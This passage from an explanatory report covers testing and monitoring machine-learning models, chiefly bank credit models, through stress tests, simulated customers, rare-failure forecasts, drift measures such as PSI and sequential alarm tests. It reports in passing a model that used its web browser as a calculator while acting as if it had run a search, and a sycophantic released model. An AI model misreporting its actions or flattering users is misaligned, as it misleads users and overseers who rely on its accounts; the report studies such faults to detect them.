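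**Robustness to noise.** Validators make small changes to the inputs and measure how much the predictions change. A model built from decision trees might raise an applicant's predicted risk from 12% to 21% when monthly income drops from $3,001 to $2,999. If the bank rejects everyone above 20%, a difference of $2 decides the loan. The altered applicants have to be plausible. For example, a lower income raises the ratio of debt to income, so validators have to change both. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) points out that most research on such tests assumes a model is equally sensitive in good and bad economic times. A bank could check this assumption by repeating the tests on applications from a recession.

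A model can be stable and still perform poorly. In *Machine Learning Enabled Early Warning System For Financial Distress* (2025), researchers altered inflation, economic growth and two other inputs of a model that predicts financial distress. The AUC moved only from 0.463 to 0.471, which they interpreted as limited sensitivity to shocks, but both values are worse than chance. A model that ignored its inputs would pass every noise test, so validators need to consider noise test results alongside accuracy and the tests that change inputs in ways that should affect the output.

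**Resilience to shift.** Validators score the model on different periods and customer groups, and under simulated conditions such as a recession. They also identify the inputs that matter most to the predictions and measure how far the distribution of each has moved. If a model relies heavily on income, for instance, a sudden influx of low-income applicants could worsen its predictions more than an equally large change in a minor input. The bank then knows which inputs to watch most closely after release. These tests can also help it choose between models that perform equally well on ordinary test data.

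Some banks may buy a model that a supplier has trained on many kinds of tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) warns that general evidence that such a model is robust does not establish that it is robust for a particular bank's customers. The supplier's updates can also change predictions even when the bank's own developers have changed nothing, so the bank should repeat its stress tests after each update.

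AI agents can now run some of these tests, but people still need to check their work. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (2025) includes a log in which an agent wrote code to test a credit model under extreme conditions. The first version of the code did not call the model's prediction function, so it could not have tested the predictions.

### Simulated customers

A table of past cases can't fully test a language model that talks to customers, because each answer affects what the customer says next. Developers therefore often have a second language model play the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench, a widely used collection of such tests, in which each task consists of a persona, a goal and a database of the customer's orders or bookings. The agent talks to the simulated customer and uses tools to read or change the database.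 According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeds only if the database ends in the one correct state and the customer receives all the information they requested.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents a banking version with 97 tasks and about 700 documents on products and rules. Fixed instructions steer the simulated customer towards edge cases, and a language model generates the rest of the customer's behaviour. For example, after the agent has frozen all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer might mention having found one in a jacket pocket. In March 2026, the best system completed 25.5% of the tasks on a single try, and no system completed more than 13.4% four times in a row. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a later best score of 51.3%.

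Repeating each task shows whether failures are spread evenly or concentrated in certain tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks, some set in an online bank. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks 20 times in a row. If every task had the same 66.5% chance of success, 20 successes in a row would occur about 0.03% of the time. The model must therefore complete nearly half of the tasks almost every time and fail often on the others. An organisation could limit the model to the tasks it completes reliably. Kimi-K3 would have fewer such tasks, since it succeeded in 57.4% of single attempts but completed only 17.6% of tasks 20 times in a row.

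In *FraudBench* (2026), the simulated caller is a fraudster who tries to trick a banking agent, so the correct response may be to refuse or to refer the caller to a person. Most simulated customers are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People often wrote short messages and left out details, while simulators tended to supply everything at once. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

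Simulators are hard to make realistic. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits improved but its overall resemblance to them fell. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes recent simulators designed to be insistent or manipulative. These can expose other weaknesses, but an agent's success rate with them does not predict its success with ordinary customers. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites research showing that simulators imitate some demographic and dialect groups less faithfully than others, so a bank could overlook problems that affect only some of its customers. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. Even this may not match live use, because their participants played assigned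 roles and had none of their own money at stake.

The scoring can be wrong as well. When people rated conversations that τ-bench had scored, they judged 71% of the failures successful and a third of the successes unsuccessful or only partly successful. But human ratings aren't enough by themselves either, because customers can't always tell whether an agent has broken a bank's rules.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

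The 3/n rule treats all clean tests alike, but some come closer to failure than others. A language model may answer the same question safely 999 times and dangerously once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast failures that never occurred in testing. They proceed as follows:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability p that the model gives a bad answer.
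2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter after release, such as one query in 100,000.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose a bank tests its chatbot with 1,000 queries and estimates how likely each one is to make the chatbot promise a loan to someone who doesn't qualify. To keep the arithmetic simple, the line below goes through two points instead of ten, and the factor is two-thirds.

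| Number of queries | Probability of a false promise on the riskiest one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |

Rare failures also become more likely over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries had a 0.001% chance of producing a false promise, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that a language model had written to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000 others, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most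 of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions.

The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data and that the test queries include the riskiest kinds. If one query in 100,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test with 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including it, so the line will probably describe only the safer kinds. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, counting an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low. In Jones and colleagues' own tests, the forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, so accuracy seems to depend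 heavily on the prompts. Because the forecast can be too low, a bank can't rely on it as an upper limit.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts with 7,725 queries: 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. It divides the queries at random into test and "live" sets, so nearly every question appears in both sets in different words. This makes forecasting easier than it would be if the live questions were new.

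Another method estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt after safety training has made the failure rare. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mathematically reverse the effect of the training until failures are common enough to count, then use that count to calculate the failure rate of the safety-trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method worked for failure rates as low as about one in 100,000 with around 1,000 checked answers, whereas direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. It requires the model's word probabilities from before and after the training, which a bank that rents a closed model usually can't get.

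### Failures that nobody imagined

Testers can write tests only for failures they have thought of. OpenAI, for instance, had no release test for sycophancy until after it had released a flattering model. Testers can fill some of these gaps by writing tests based on past incidents. A Kenyan lender that has found several people's loans under one resold phone number can add a test in which several borrowers' histories are mixed together. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want findings from live monitoring to shape the next round of tests, and they warn that user complaints alone are unlikely to be enough.

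Tests built from past incidents can show whether an old fault has returned, but they may be poor at predicting how often a new model will fail. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared such tests with live results at OpenAI, which keeps a collection of real prompts that previously led its models to misbehave. When the live frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, tests using these prompts correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

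Replaying ordinary live traffic predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour. In a replay, the team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies. The sample can include conversations that cause failures nobody imagined in advance, although the checker still has to recognise those failures. Tests on past releases showed that a replay would have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release. The model had used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The team knew of no other significant new fault in the releases it studied, so this is only one success.

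The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator fault per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live system. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Where rates had changed substantially, the forecasts were better than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

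A bank can replay last month's loan applications through a new credit model in the same way and immediately see which decisions change and which predictions look odd. Without outcomes, it could not tell whether the new decisions were better. The OpenAI result concerns one company's chatbots and may not carry over to lending, where a wrong prediction is much harder to recognise than a bad reply.

A replay of one million conversations would also probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10 million, and old conversations may never trigger a fault in an ability that only the new model has. So Williams and colleagues still recommend deliberately difficult tests for rare and severe failures.

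## How monitoring against a baseline is designed

A bank can replay last month's applications through a new credit model to see which decisions would change. But the replay uses stored data, and the live software may supply different data. The bank can check for this by trying the new model on live applications before relying on it. After release, the bank compares the model's inputs, scores and results with a baseline for as long as the model is in use.

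### Shadow running and gradual release

In shadow running, the new model scores every live application while the old model still makes the decisions. Suppose a bank receives 4,000 applications a month. Within a day, its engineers can see whether the new model gets all its inputs, responds fast enough and gives the same scores as the training code for the same applications. Within a month, they can compare the two models on all 4,000 applications and see where they disagree.

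Shadow running can test the new model's extra rejections but not its extra approvals, which are the decisions that could lose the bank money. If the old model approves 200 applicants whom the new one would reject, the bank lends to them and learns after 12 months whether the new model was right. If the new model would approve 200 applicants whom the old one rejects, the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. Shadow running also can't show how borrowers would react to the new model.

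In a gradual release, which software engineers call a canary release, the bank uses the new model for a small random share of applications, say 5%, and raises the share in steps if nothing goes wrong. Both models then handle the same kinds of applicant in the same economy, so a difference in their results too large to be due to chance must come from the models or the software around them. The bank also needs to check that the split is working as intended. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the online marketplace eBay checks its own splits. In one example, an experiment that should have divided users evenly ended with 2,108 in one group and 3,183 in the other, which suggests a fault in the tracking or the code.

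Giving the new model 5% of applications can reveal a software fault quickly, but it produces only about 100 loans a month. At that rate, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the default rate from 4% to 6%, the bank would need about 1,150 loans approved by the new model. Making those loans would take almost a year, and the bank would then have to wait 12 months to see which ones default. An even split would cut the lending time to two months but would let an unproven model decide half of all applications.

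### Choosing the baseline

The bank could take its baseline from the training data, the held-out test data or a recent period of live use. Training data are plentiful and show which kinds of applicant the model learned from, so they suit checks on inputs. Held-out loans are a fairer baseline for the AUC and calibration.

A recent live period used as the baseline reflects the current software and applicants, but its outcomes are still incomplete, and a fault present from the first day would become part of the baseline. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* allows the baseline to be either held-out test data or an earlier period in which the model performed acceptably, provided the outcomes are known.

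The baseline must also cover the same kinds of cases as the live data. The bank's test data includes only loans it approved, while its live applications include people it will reject. Comparing the two would show a large shift on the first day, even if nothing had changed. The bank therefore needs one baseline of applications for monitoring inputs and scores, and another of loans for monitoring outcomes. If applications vary by season, it can compare each December with earlier Decembers.

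Some monitoring systems use a rolling baseline, such as the previous month, which can hide slow change. Suppose the riskiest group of applicants grows by 2 percentage points a month, from 20% of applications to 44% after a year. The population stability index (PSI) never exceeds 0.003 when each month is compared with the one before, but it reaches 0.27 when the final month is compared with the original baseline, above the customary alarm level of 0.25. A rolling baseline is still useful for catching sudden faults, so a bank can run both. The bank should replace the fixed baseline only by a recorded decision, because an automatic update could make deteriorated performance the standard for later comparisons.

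### What each layer can detect

No single check covers every fault, so a monitoring plan has several layers. For the bank's credit model, they might look like this:

| Layer | What the bank checks | How soon it knows | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Missing incomes, unmatched records, out-of-date credit files | Minutes to a day | Broken data feeds and software faults | Wrong values that look normal |
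| Input drift | Spread of incomes, debts and job types | Days to a month | New kinds of applicant | Changed risk among familiar applicants |
| Score drift | Spread of predicted risks | Days to a month | Input changes that affect predictions | Changes that cancel out |
| Early outcomes | Missed first payments, arrears after three months | One to four months | Some fraud, loans that were unaffordable from the start | Borrowers who get into trouble later |
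| Final outcomes | AUC and calibration | 12 months or more | Lasting changes in performance | Applicants the bank rejected |
| Subgroups | The same checks by product, region or job type | Longer than for all borrowers | Failures that an average hides | Groups that nobody thought to define |
| Business results | Approvals, overrides, losses, profit | A day for approvals, months for losses | Problems outside the model | The cause of the problem |

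Data quality checks come first because a data fault can look like a change in customers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the software fails to match some users to their listening records, it fills in zero, and they look inactive. The data would look much the same if those users had really stopped listening, but in that case more of them would leave. A count of unmatched records can distinguish the two cases. The size of a fault is a poor guide to the damage it does. The paper notes that losing a whole group of columns might hardly matter, while a short delay in updating one important input could do serious harm.

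**Input drift.** A population can change because of the economy, business strategy, company policy or regulation (Yurdakul, 2018, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*). An input can also change while the people stay the same. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender looks up everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign, every potential customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier. A drift measure shows a shift whether or not the customers themselves have changed, so someone has to investigate the cause.

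Scorecards usually sort inputs such as income into groups. Du Pisanie and colleagues advise checking both the groups and the original values. Incomes could fall steadily within a group for months before many applicants move into a lower one, and only the original values would show the change early.

**Score drift.** Scores combine the inputs as the model uses them, so a change in an unimportant input barely affects them. But changes in different inputs can offset each other. If applicants' incomes fall while their recorded arrears fall, the average predicted risk may stay the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that an analyst who looked only at this average would wrongly conclude that the population was stable.

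**Early outcomes.** For a loan made on 1 July with its first payment due on 1 August, the bank can count a missed first payment within days of the due date. A sudden rise in missed first payments may mean that fraudsters have found a way through the checks, that the bank is lending to people who can't afford the payments, or that it has set up its direct debits incorrectly. A steady rate is only mildly reassuring, since many borrowers default months later, after losing a job or falling ill. As with the OCC's comparison of loans at the same age, the baseline has to be the rate of missed first payments on earlier loans, not their final default rate.

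If errors double among self-employed applicants, who make up a fifth of the total, the overall error rate may barely change. Checking each subgroup separately can reveal the problem, but each check covers fewer loans and so needs more time. A bank that adds checks for dozens of groups will also get more false alarms.

**Business results.** A model can keep performing well while business results get worse. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, a marketing model's inputs and predictions stay stable, but the agent who phones the customers affects how many accept the offer. Business results also help show whether a drift alarm matters, because a shift that is easy to detect statistically may have no effect on losses. They rarely identify the cause of a problem, so the bank needs the other layers of monitoring too. None of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed covers an entire system,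 and most of the monitoring described in those sources focuses on the prediction step.

### PSI and its cut-offs

PSI is the most widely used measure of population change in credit risk, according to Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*. To calculate it, the bank divides scores or input values into bands and compares each band's live share, p, with its baseline share, q:

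PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Suppose the bank chose its five score bands so that each contained 20% of the baseline applications.

| Score band | Baseline share | Live share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (safest) | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 5 (riskiest) | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | **0.135** |

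Band 5 accounts for half of the total, although band 1 also changed by 10 points. This is because the formula uses ratios, and halving a share is a bigger change in ratio than raising it by half.

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved from its baseline, but not whether the change is good or bad. Suppose 20% of borrowers are in each of five risk bands at baseline, and the bands have default rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 11%. A move towards the safer bands, to shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, lowers the expected default rate from 5% to 3.75% and gives a PSI of 0.135. The opposite move, to 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, raises the expected default rate to 6.25% and gives the same PSI.

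By convention, the bank would take no action at a PSI below 0.1, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25. Potgieter and colleagues trace these cut-offs to an example in a 1994 book by Edward Lewis and call them arbitrary. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) gives lower cut-offs of 0.02 and 0.10, under which the bank would already need to recalibrate the model at its PSI of 0.135.

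Neither set of cut-offs takes account of the number of cases. Even with no drift, two random samples from the same population differ slightly, so PSI is above zero. With B bands, N baseline cases and M live cases, its expected value follows from an approximation that Nie and colleagues use:

expected PSI without drift ≈ (B − 1) × (1/N + 1/M)

| Bands | Baseline cases | Live cases | Expected PSI without drift |
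|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 200 | 0.046 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.181 |

Chance can't explain a PSI of 0.135 with 4,000 applications in a month, but it easily could at a small branch with 50 applications and ten bands. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested a PSI monitor with a limit of 0.2 on data without drift. With 50 cases a day, the monitor raised an alarm on all 30 days.

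Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 with no drift. The population stability index (PSI) was at least 0.25 in 2.3% of samples when they used five bands and in 23.6% when they used ten. They also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1. In samples of 500, the measured PSI almost never reached 0.25, which they consider a failure to detect the shift. Whether it is a failure depends on whether a shift of 0.1 matters to the bank, since a shift that small should not normally exceed a limit of 0.25.

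An alternative starts from a tolerance, such as a change of up to 5 percentage points in any band's share of cases. It uses the Pearson chi-square measure, Σ (p − q)² / q, and calculates an alarm limit from the tolerance, the number of cases and the number of bands. If no band's share changes by more than 5 points, the average default rate can't change by more than 5% of the sum of the bands' default rates. For example, if those rates sum to 25%, the average can change by at most 1.25 percentage points. This bound covers only changes in the mix of cases, because it assumes that the default rate within each band stays the same.

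### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and calibration tracking

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two distributions without dividing them into bands. In monitoring, it measures the largest gap between the cumulative shares of baseline scores and live scores. The KS statistic for ranking ability uses the same calculation to compare the scores of good and bad borrowers.

In the PSI example, the two safest bands held 40% of baseline applications and 55% of live ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. With 10,000 baseline cases and 4,000 live ones, chance alone would produce a gap above about 2.5 points in only one test out of 20. This 2.5-point limit applies to the original scores, before they are grouped into bands. Potgieter and colleagues point out that the test is harder to use on banded scores, because its limits then depend on the share of baseline cases in each band.

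The KS test accounts for sample size, but a detectable change can be too small to matter. With a million cases in each sample, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would trigger an alert. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss this weakness of statistical tests in large samples and suggest also reporting how much the two distributions overlap. In the example, the overlap is 85%, so 15% of the applications would have to change bands to restore the baseline.

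Once outcomes arrive, the bank can track calibration by comparing expected and observed defaults. For one month's 2,000 loans, the results might be:

| Predicted risk | Loans | Expected defaults | Observed defaults | Excess in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 4% | 800 | 32 | 40 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 | 55 | 2.5 |
| **All** | 2,000 | 80 | 107 | 3.1 |

The safest band has the largest relative excess, at 50%, but this is weak evidence because it is only four extra defaults. The total gives a clearer signal than any single band because all three have more defaults than expected. These standard errors assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so the bank should expect larger swings than the standard errors imply.

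### Controlling false alarms from repeated checks

Monitoring repeats the same tests every month. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A bank that tests 20 inputs every month runs 240 tests a year and can expect about 12 false alarms. It could reduce them by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, but an alarm would then require much stronger evidence, and the tests would miss more real changes.

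Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a sequential test, which remains valid however often the bank looks at the results. It tests whether the model's errors have increased by more than an agreed amount, so it ignores harmless drift. For the credit model, it could work as follows:

1. The bank decides how much worse the error rate may get, say 2 percentage points, and how likely a false alarm may be over the model's whole life, say 5%.
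2. It calculates an upper bound for the error rate in testing. If the model got 7% of 20,000 test loans wrong, the bank can be 97.5% confident that the true rate was below about 8.0%.
3. It adds the tolerance, which gives an alarm limit of 10.0%.
4. Each month, it adds the loans with newly completed outcomes to all the earlier ones and calculates a lower bound for the average live error rate.
5. It raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the limit.

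The lower bound has to allow for every past and future check. One simple way is to subtract a margin from the measured error rate. If k is the number of monthly checks so far and n the number of completed loans, the margin is:

√( ln(π²k² / 0.15) / 2n )

The k² makes each new check stricter than the last, so that the chances of a false alarm add up to no more than 2.5% even over an unlimited number of checks. The other 2.5% covers the uncertainty in the test result. If 12% of live predictions are wrong from the start and 2,000 loans complete each month, the results are:

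| Month of completed outcomes | Measured error rate | Lower bound | Alarm (limit 10.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8.8% | no |
| 2 | 12% | 9.4% | no |
| 3 | 12% | 9.7% | no |
| 4 | 12% | 9.9% | no |
| 5 | 12% | 10.1% | yes |

Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that account for how much the errors vary, which would usually give an earlier alarm. The test still requires outcomes, and the outcome window for the fifth month of loans closes about 17 months after the model's release. A bank that wants an earlier warning has to apply the method to missed first payments or early arrears as well. The method also needs a measure with a fixed maximum, such as the error rate or the Brier score, so losses in dollars would need a cap.

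A long period of good performance can delay the alarm, because the test averages over the model's whole live history. If the error rate stayed at 7% for the first 12 months of loans and then rose to 12%, the simple version above would need about three more years to raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and responding to the first alarm from any of them. With a new test each month, the bank would again detect the change after five months of affected loans. This approach replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with a guarantee that they come at least 20 months apart on average.

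### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

A model's own probabilities can provide an estimate of its performance on the day it makes its predictions. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, add up the predicted probabilities to estimate how many predictions of each kind will prove right or wrong. Suppose the bank approves 2,000 applicants with an average predicted risk of 4% and rejects 2,000 with an average of 30%. The estimates are:

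- 80 defaults among the approved applicants (2,000 × 4%)
- 600 defaults among the rejected ones, had they received loans (2,000 × 30%)

By this estimate, the model catches 600 of 680 potential defaulters, or about 88%. If borrowers default independently, the number of defaults among the approved will usually be between about 63 and 97. A year later the bank can check the estimate of 80 defaults among approved borrowers, but it can never check the estimate of 600, because those applicants were not given loans.

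The method assumes that the model is well calibrated on the live cases. If every applicant's risk doubled while the inputs stayed the same, the estimate would still be 80 defaults when the true expected number was 160. So the method can show that the bank now receives more applicants who are hard to classify, but not that the same kinds of applicants have become riskier.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that corrects the probabilities for a new mix of inputs. In tests on more than 900 combinations of models and US census data sets, it estimated performance more accurately than the alternatives. Białek works for NannyML, which makes monitoring software. In a presentation of the method, Kivimäki (2025) notes that it may fail if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes or if live cases lie outside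 the range of the old data.

A data fault can also break these methods. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* compared two ways of estimating performance for the streaming service. The first assumes that the users have changed, and gives more weight to old users who resemble the current ones. The second assumes that only the recorded data have changed, and keeps the old users' outcomes. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of departing users the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

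| What changed | Assuming no change | Assuming the users changed | Assuming the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of the users' activity was recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but when the assumption was wrong, the estimate was worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same. A bank should therefore check its data feeds before trusting such an estimate.

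A small number of known outcomes can replace the assumption about calibration. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to predict the outcomes of many cases, then corrects the bias in those predictions with a few known outcomes. Suppose a bank uses this method to monitor a fraud model, and the second model's predictions imply that the fraud model's error rate is 6% across all recent payments. For 100 randomly chosen payments that staff have investigated, the predictions imply 5%, but the true rate is 8%. The corrected estimate for all recent payments is 6% + (8% − 5%), or 9%.

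Zhang and colleagues then apply the sequential test to these estimates, and its guarantee against false alarms holds no matter how poor the guesses are. They contrast this with methods that use no outcomes, which depend on assumptions about calibration that are hard to check. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) is an attempt at a sequential test that uses no outcomes. The correction is less useful for loans than for fraud, because a bank can pay someone to investigate a payment now but has to wait to find out whether a borrower will default.

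### From an alarm to a decision

An alarm is useful only if someone has to act on it. Naveed and colleagues find that software already does much of the observing and alerting, but people still do much of the investigating and responding. The bank needs to decide in advance who receives each alarm, how soon they must respond and who may change or stop the model. A data engineer might have an hour to look into a missing data feed, while the head of consumer lending, who owns the model, might have a week to respond to a calibration alarm.

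Many banks use amber and red limits. Crossing the amber limit might prompt an analyst to investigate, while crossing the red limit might require the model's owner to decide whether to restrict it. The limits should reflect the cost of a mistake. If a rise of 1 percentage point in the default rate would wipe out the profit on a product, an amber limit of 2 points would trigger too late.

Diagnosis can start with the quickest checks. The analyst first asks whether chance could explain the alarm, then looks at data quality and recent software changes. If these reveal nothing, the next step is to reweight the baseline to the current mix of applicants, as Wang does for the KS statistic. If outcomes are available, the analyst also checks ranking ability and calibration separately. The response depends on the findings:

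| Finding | Response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A data feed or piece of software is faulty | Fix it and score the affected applications again | Some loans have already gone out |
| Ranking holds, but predictions are too low or too high | Recalibrate | Needs recent outcomes or an assumption about the new default rate |
| A known event will affect some borrowers, and outcomes are not yet available | Adjust the predictions by hand | Relies on judgement |
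| The relation between inputs and outcomes has changed | Retrain on newer loans | Complete outcomes are at least a year old |
| The problem began with a new version | Roll back to the previous one | The older version may also be out of date |
| No available version is good enough | Withdraw the model and send cases to underwriters | Slower, and underwriters make mistakes too |

If several data faults occur at once, the bank can estimate which one to fix first. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* proposes reproducing each fault in old data whose outcomes are known. For example, the bank could delete the incomes from half of its test loans and measure how much worse the model does. Because the damage can depend on who is applying, the paper also reweights the old cases to match current applicants.

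A manual adjustment needs an end date. Suppose a building slump leads the bank to add 3 percentage points to the predicted risk of every construction worker. A year later it recalibrates the model on loans from the slump, so the predictions include the extra risk. If nobody removes the adjustment, the bank counts that risk twice and rejects construction workers who would have repaid.

Retraining a model only on loans that it approved itself can do harm. If the model approves people with recent arrears only when the rest of their application is excellent, it biases the data in the same way as loan officers who do so. After retraining on those loans, the model may start approving ordinary applicants with arrears, and the bank would see the full effect only a year later.

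When a model overestimates risk, the error can last indefinitely. Suppose a bank rejects every applicant whose predicted risk is above 20%, and its model predicts 25% for applicants with a credit history from abroad, whose true risk is 6%. The bank never lends to these applicants, so it never collects the outcomes that would reveal the error or allow retraining to correct it.

The bank can reduce both problems by keeping older loans in the training data and by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject. If it approves 1% of 2,000 rejections a month, it gains 240 such loans a year. Each counts 100 times in retraining to represent all the applicants the bank would normally reject. At a default rate of 30% and a loss of $3,000 per default, this costs about $216,000 a year before interest income. The sample may still include few people with foreign credit histories,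 so the bank might sample more heavily from groups it knows little about and give those loans less weight. Some borrowers will also be left with debts they can't repay. The bank could exclude the applicants with the highest predicted risk, but it then couldn't check whether those predictions are right.

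## Tests of the monitors themselves

Monitoring takes staff time, and a bank that relies on it may look less closely elsewhere. The bank therefore needs to know how often its monitors catch real problems in time and how often they raise false alarms.

### Evidence from live use

The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 94 sources, 78 of which present a monitoring approach or tool. The table divides those 78 by where they appeared.

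| Evidence | Academic publications | Websites, preprints and similar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled tests | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| **Total** | 24 | 54 | 78 |

Most of the untested approaches come from the websites of monitoring tools. These sites often report how much customers use a tool. Superwise, for example, reports having monitored more than 10 billion model predictions, which doesn't show how many faults it found or missed. Of the 24 academic papers, 21 report some kind of test, but the review left out methods that no practitioner had built or used, so it omits many academic experiments that used only benchmark data.

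Of the 24 offline or controlled tests, 22 used stored data and two were user studies. Companies ran six of the nine live evaluations, and academic researchers ran three. The review does not tabulate the results of the live evaluations. It cites four as examples, covering a data validation platform, a framework for public policy models, a filter that protects a language model from manipulation, and LinkedIn's model monitor. These systems do such different jobs that a combined success rate would mean little. Across all the evaluations, the usual measures are accuracy, speed and data quality, and few sources measure whether monitoring helped staff or the business.

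LinkedIn's monitor, described in *AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), is the closest of the four to a bank's checks on inputs and scores. Each day it calculates figures such as the average and the share of missing values for every input, and similar figures for the model's scores. A neural network predicts a normal range for each figure from the previous 14 or 28 days, and the system flags values outside that range. It filters out the less important flags, using information such as how much the model relies on an input, and emails the rest to the model's owners.

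LinkedIn had used AlerTiger on most of its live models for more than a year. AlerTiger found several faults, and business results improved significantly after engineers fixed them. This is good evidence that monitoring inputs can help, although it does not show how many faults the system missed. Because AlerTiger's predictions use at most 28 days of history, a slow decline could go undetected, as it can with any rolling baseline.

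### False alarms when nothing has changed

Singh measured false alarms from drift detectors in an experiment with no drift. According to Singh, research on these detectors, including Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton's *Failing Loudly* (2019), has mostly applied each detector once to an artificial shift. A single test cannot show how false alarms add up over weeks of monitoring.

The experiment used about 30,000 US census records with 14 inputs. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the same population as the baseline, so every alarm was false. The five detectors were:

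- the population stability index (PSI), with ten bins and an alarm limit of 0.2
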